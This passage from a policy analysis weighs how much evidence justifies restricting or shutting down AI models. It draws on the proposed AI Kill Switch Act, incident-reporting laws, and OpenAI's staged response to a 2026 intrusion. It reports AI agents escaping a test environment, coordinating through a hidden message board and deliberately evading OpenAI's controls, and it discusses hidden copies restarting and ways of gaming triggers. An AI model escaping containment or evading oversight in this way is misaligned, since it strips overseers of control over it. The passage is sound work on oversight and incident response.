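Officials should use the narrowest restriction likely to work. They might suspend a single account, then a capability such as running code, then a checkpoint, and only then the whole model. The bill also suggests slowing a model down, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving services this way would be particularly useful to a hospital that can't manage without the software.

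An order can have much wider effects than its wording suggests. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. An official who estimated *C* from the foreign users alone would have set the threshold far too low. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

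Faster review also lowers the threshold, so officials can act on weaker evidence. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If the secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, so an innocent company could wait a week for an answer, and longer for a court ruling. If a mistaken shutdown does 1 unit of harm a day and *B* is 50, the threshold is 2% when a reviewer can lift the order after one day and 12% when it takes seven.

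The bill sets no expiry date for orders. Like a restriction based on a forecast, an order should expire, perhaps after three days, unless officials can justify renewing it.

### OpenAI's staged shutdown

OpenAI's response to the July intrusion followed roughly this order, although the company had not adopted it as a plan. In the later stages, the company stopped training and inference (running a trained model).

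| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What it knew about Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | The active ExploitGym runs, then the whole evaluation | Nothing linked the alert to Hugging Face until the matches of 20 July |
| By 23 July | All reported workloads using the research model's family | It had publicly accepted that its agents were responsible |
| 25 July | All training and inference for the research model and models derived from it | The same, while the inquiry continued |
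| 29 July | One more checkpoint from the family, which staff had missed | The same |

The first stage shows that a measure that causes little disruption requires little evidence about which system is responsible. The alert about OpenAI's own network was enough reason to stop a test, whatever had happened at Hugging Face. The shutdown then widened from the test to the model family and its derivatives.

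The interval between the first two stages is harder to assess. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model, and only for internal research, so pausing it would have harmed few people. The matches of 20 July were more than enough to justify a pause that day. But OpenAI gives only the date by which staff had reported the workloads shut down, and doesn't say when anyone ordered the shutdown. It may have spent the three days deciding or finding every copy. The checkpoint found on 29 July suggests that finding the copies was at least part of the problem.

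That checkpoint also shows why a report of a completed shutdown needs checking. Under the bill, officials would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's activity data. A developer could prepare by keeping a current list of where each checkpoint is running.

OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions no withdrawal of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI had a reasonable case for leaving it on sale, since many customers relied on it, it had played a small part, and the test version had run without the usual safeguards. But most of the evidence for that case was in OpenAI's own records, so someone outside the company should have reviewed the decision while it was being made.

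OpenAI decides separately whether to restart each workload, and requires a restricted environment, network limits, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber evaluations. This approach is much more cautious than the restart of 7 July, but it mainly requires safeguards to be present, and it would be better to require a finding that they work. For example, an outside team could spend a week trying to get out of the rebuilt environment, and the workload would stay off if the team succeeded.

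### Restricting models or pursuing people

When a person has misused a model, officials can act against the model, the person or both. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. They were part of the same series as the exercise that Smith and colleagues described. In the scenario, an accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a global pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons.

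The participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it was more useful to restrict AI models or to concentrate on particular threat actors, and on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer".

An invented example shows how these two judgements are connected. Several groups want to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding this year with a certain model and a 0.6% chance without it. Arresting the members of one group removes that group's 1% risk. Withdrawing the model lowers each group's risk by 0.4 percentage points, so it removes more risk than the arrest if there are at least three groups. If three quarters of the groups would find an equally good model elsewhere, withdrawal lowers the risk by an average of only 0.1 points per group, and it removes more than the arrest only if there are more than ten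 groups. But if no group could succeed without such a model, as "game changer" suggests, and no substitute were available, withdrawal would remove the full 1% risk from every group, and two groups would be enough for it to remove more than the arrest.

The two measures also require different evidence. To arrest somebody, the police need evidence about that person, such as purchases or messages. To restrict a model, officials need to know how much it helps and what its users would turn to instead. They can learn little about either from proof that one suspect used it. Officials with a strong case against one person and weak evidence of uplift should pursue that person and suspend their accounts. If investigators keep finding the same model in unrelated plots, and rival models are less helpful, the case for restricting it becomes much stronger.

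The participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which work against both natural and engineered viruses. They had just been through an imagined pandemic, and their ranking reflects their judgement rather than a measurement of what saves the most lives. Better surveillance is still a sensible first choice, because officials could fund it without settling the argument about models and people.

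### Duties to report and powers to shut down

A law can require a company to report an incident to the authorities, or it can let the authorities shut the system down. A mistaken report does much less harm than a mistaken shutdown, so a duty to report should require much weaker evidence.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all create duties to report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would create both a duty and a power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

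| Law | Duty or power | Required finding | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents | A causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one; after a death, suspicion is enough | 15 days in general, 10 after a death, 2 for widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Adopted, but the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027 |
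| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents | An incident has occurred, which for most categories requires actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents | An incident has occurred; the version passed in 2025 also counted a reasonable belief that one had | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
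| AI Kill Switch Act: report | Large AI companies would have to report covered incidents | The company is aware of an incident | 15 days | Bill in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act: order | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a restriction or shutdown | The secretary determines that an incident has occurred | None | Bill in committee |

The EU's rule requires weaker evidence for a report when somebody has died. The threshold formula supports this, because reporting is still a small burden and finding the cause quickly matters more.

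All the general deadlines are long compared with the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents took control of several groups of servers within 13 hours. A report that arrives 15 days later will rarely stop the attack, though it may help other companies and the eventual inquiry.

Many of the triggers also require harm to have already happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to injury or damage, and that the EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm in nearly every category. A developer may see its model help somebody with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next. According to Gomez and colleagues, the only SB 53 category that doesn't require confirmed harm covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

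The Kill Switch bill is broader in this respect. Its covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system and the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, even if no one is hurt. But if a terrorist persuaded a model to help plan an outbreak, and the model neither hid anything nor resisted control, that would probably not be a covered incident until at least ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. Companies might have to be able to slow or suspend a model in response to a "credible risk", but the secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, and the bill doesn't say how sure the secretary must be.

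The bill might also have missed much of the Hugging Face intrusion, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The intrusion began in a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never released. But the testing exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Some of the agents also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Lawmakers could settle the matter by ending the exclusion as soon as a system under test reaches an outside network without permission.

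### Proposals for agreeing thresholds in advance

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks. It recommends that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. It also suggests that governments consider making reports mandatory and protect employees who raise concerns. A rehearsal might have revealed that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board.

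Gruetzemacher sets out the actions in more detail. He groups them into three classes:

- Class 0 needs no serious restriction of infrastructure. It includes closer monitoring, isolating a system and, at most, disrupting a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down computing clusters or disconnecting parts of a network.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure on a large scale, including power. It could harm billions of people, so he reserves it for an imminent loss of human control over the future.

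He also distinguishes accidental losses of control from adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These trigger automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse. He recommends deliberate measures against an adversary, kept in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone, because a hidden copy of the system could otherwise start up again as soon as the measures were lifted.

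Officials may not know which kind they are facing. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had planned, which looks accidental, but they also deliberately got round OpenAI's controls. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap. In doubtful cases, officials should begin with a circuit-breaker, because a mistake is easy to undo, and move to longer-lasting measures if the behaviour returns after the reset.

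His framework leaves out detection and verification, so it gives little guidance on how strong the evidence must be. The main exception is Class 2, which requires "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level. He concedes that such confidence may be impossible to reach quickly. The most destructive measures therefore need the strongest evidence in the cases that leave the least time to collect it, and preparation can only partly solve this. Backup supplies of food, medicine and power would reduce the harm from a mistaken shutdown, which would lower the threshold of evidence needed to order one.

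Gomez and colleagues address the earlier decision of whether an incident needs an international response. Their framework has eight criteria and three possible results (*escalate*, *alert* and *discard*). The first step is to judge whether AI was a causal factor and record how confident that judgment is. Three kinds of event then lead to escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. They modeled this rule on the World Health Organization's requirement that countries always report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few people are ill.

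When tested on ten incidents, the framework led to escalation for five, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI, alerts for two, and no further action for three. One of the three discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Discarding it may have been right for an international body, but the case shows how much depends on the first question, whether AI played a causal role. If investigators must answer that before anything else can happen, doubt about attribution can delay even a warning that is easy to issue. For the first three actions in the table, it would be better to ask about AI's role later.

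### Fixed triggers and discretion

An attacker who knows the agreed thresholds can stay just below them. If a provider investigates only accounts with more than 1,000 suspicious requests a day, an attacker can spread 18,000 requests over 20 accounts. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a root cause and judge them together, as EU rules already require financial firms to do with related computer failures. An attacker can also set off a trigger on purpose. Gruetzemacher wants a circuit-breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised. That is the safe choice when the system is dangerous, but it gives anyone who wants to disrupt a useful service a reason to attack the breaker.

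Companies can exploit fixed rules too. If the duty to report begins when a developer becomes aware of an incident, it can avoid looking for incidents. If testing is exempt, it can describe more of its work as testing. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet only the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer.

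*Reason* also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, which gives the concern some support. But the text has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

Triggers based on past cases will also miss new kinds of cases. Before July 2026, for example, few people would have written a trigger for agents that leave each other notes in folder names. Gomez and colleagues found that existing rules are designed around single events and work poorly for harm that builds up over millions of conversations.

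Leaving everything to officials' judgement avoids these problems but invites delay, because an official who orders a needless pause will be criticised the same day, while the harm from waiting may never be traced to whoever waited. OpenAI's on-call staff had discretion on 27 June and let the test continue. Discretion also leaves the public unsure what the rules are. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would operate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

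The better approach can depend on how much discretion delays action. In a hypothetical year with two real incidents, each does 20 units of harm a day until someone stops it, or 100 units in total if no one does.

| Approach | Harm from missed incidents | Harm from delay | Harm from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed triggers, which catch 80% of incidents at once | 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
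| Discretion, which catches 95% after two days | 10 | 76 | 5 | 91 |
| Both, with officials looking for what the triggers miss | 10 | 12 | 35 | 57 |

If officials took only one day, discretion alone would result in 53 units of harm, less than triggers alone, but the combination would still be best, at 51. That advantage depends on false alarms doing little harm. If each did four times as much harm, the combination would result in 156 units with a one-day delay, compared with only 68 for discretion alone.

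This suggests fixed triggers for the actions at the top of the table and discretion for those at the bottom. An agreed sign, such as an agent reaching a forbidden network, could automatically lead to preserving records, warning likely victims and starting a short pause. Officials should still be free to take these steps when no trigger has fired, and anyone who overrides a trigger should have to record the reason at the time. No trigger should lead automatically to a public accusation, the destruction of a model or an attack on another country.

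### The US–China incident channel

If the suspected agents are running in another country, officials may need its government's help even to preserve records there, let alone pause anything. In September 2026, after President Trump and President Xi met in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and that the White House said the next talks would take place by November.

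The two announcements use different terms. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising a channel for "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's version refers to "AI incidents". The difference is probably harmless, but neither quoted statement defines an incident.

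The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that agents in its sensitive infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack.

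The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. As of late November 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was working.

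A government's simple denial would be weak evidence, as a developer's is, but records could be much stronger. Suppose, using invented figures, that American officials think there is a 40% chance that China's government launched an attack. The Chinese government then sends records showing that AI agents had escaped from a Chinese company. If an innocent government would produce convincing records 60% of the time and a guilty one 10% of the time, the probability that China's government launched the attack falls to 10%. The two governments could therefore agree in advance on a short list of facts to exchange, such as hostnames, stolen credentials and the times of the main events, the kinds of detail that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared on 20 July.

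Each side would worry about revealing its weaknesses or intelligence sources. They could limit the first message to a warning and a request to preserve records, neither of which accuses anyone. Testing the channel beforehand with an invented incident would help, because officials who have never used it may hesitate to trust it during an attack.
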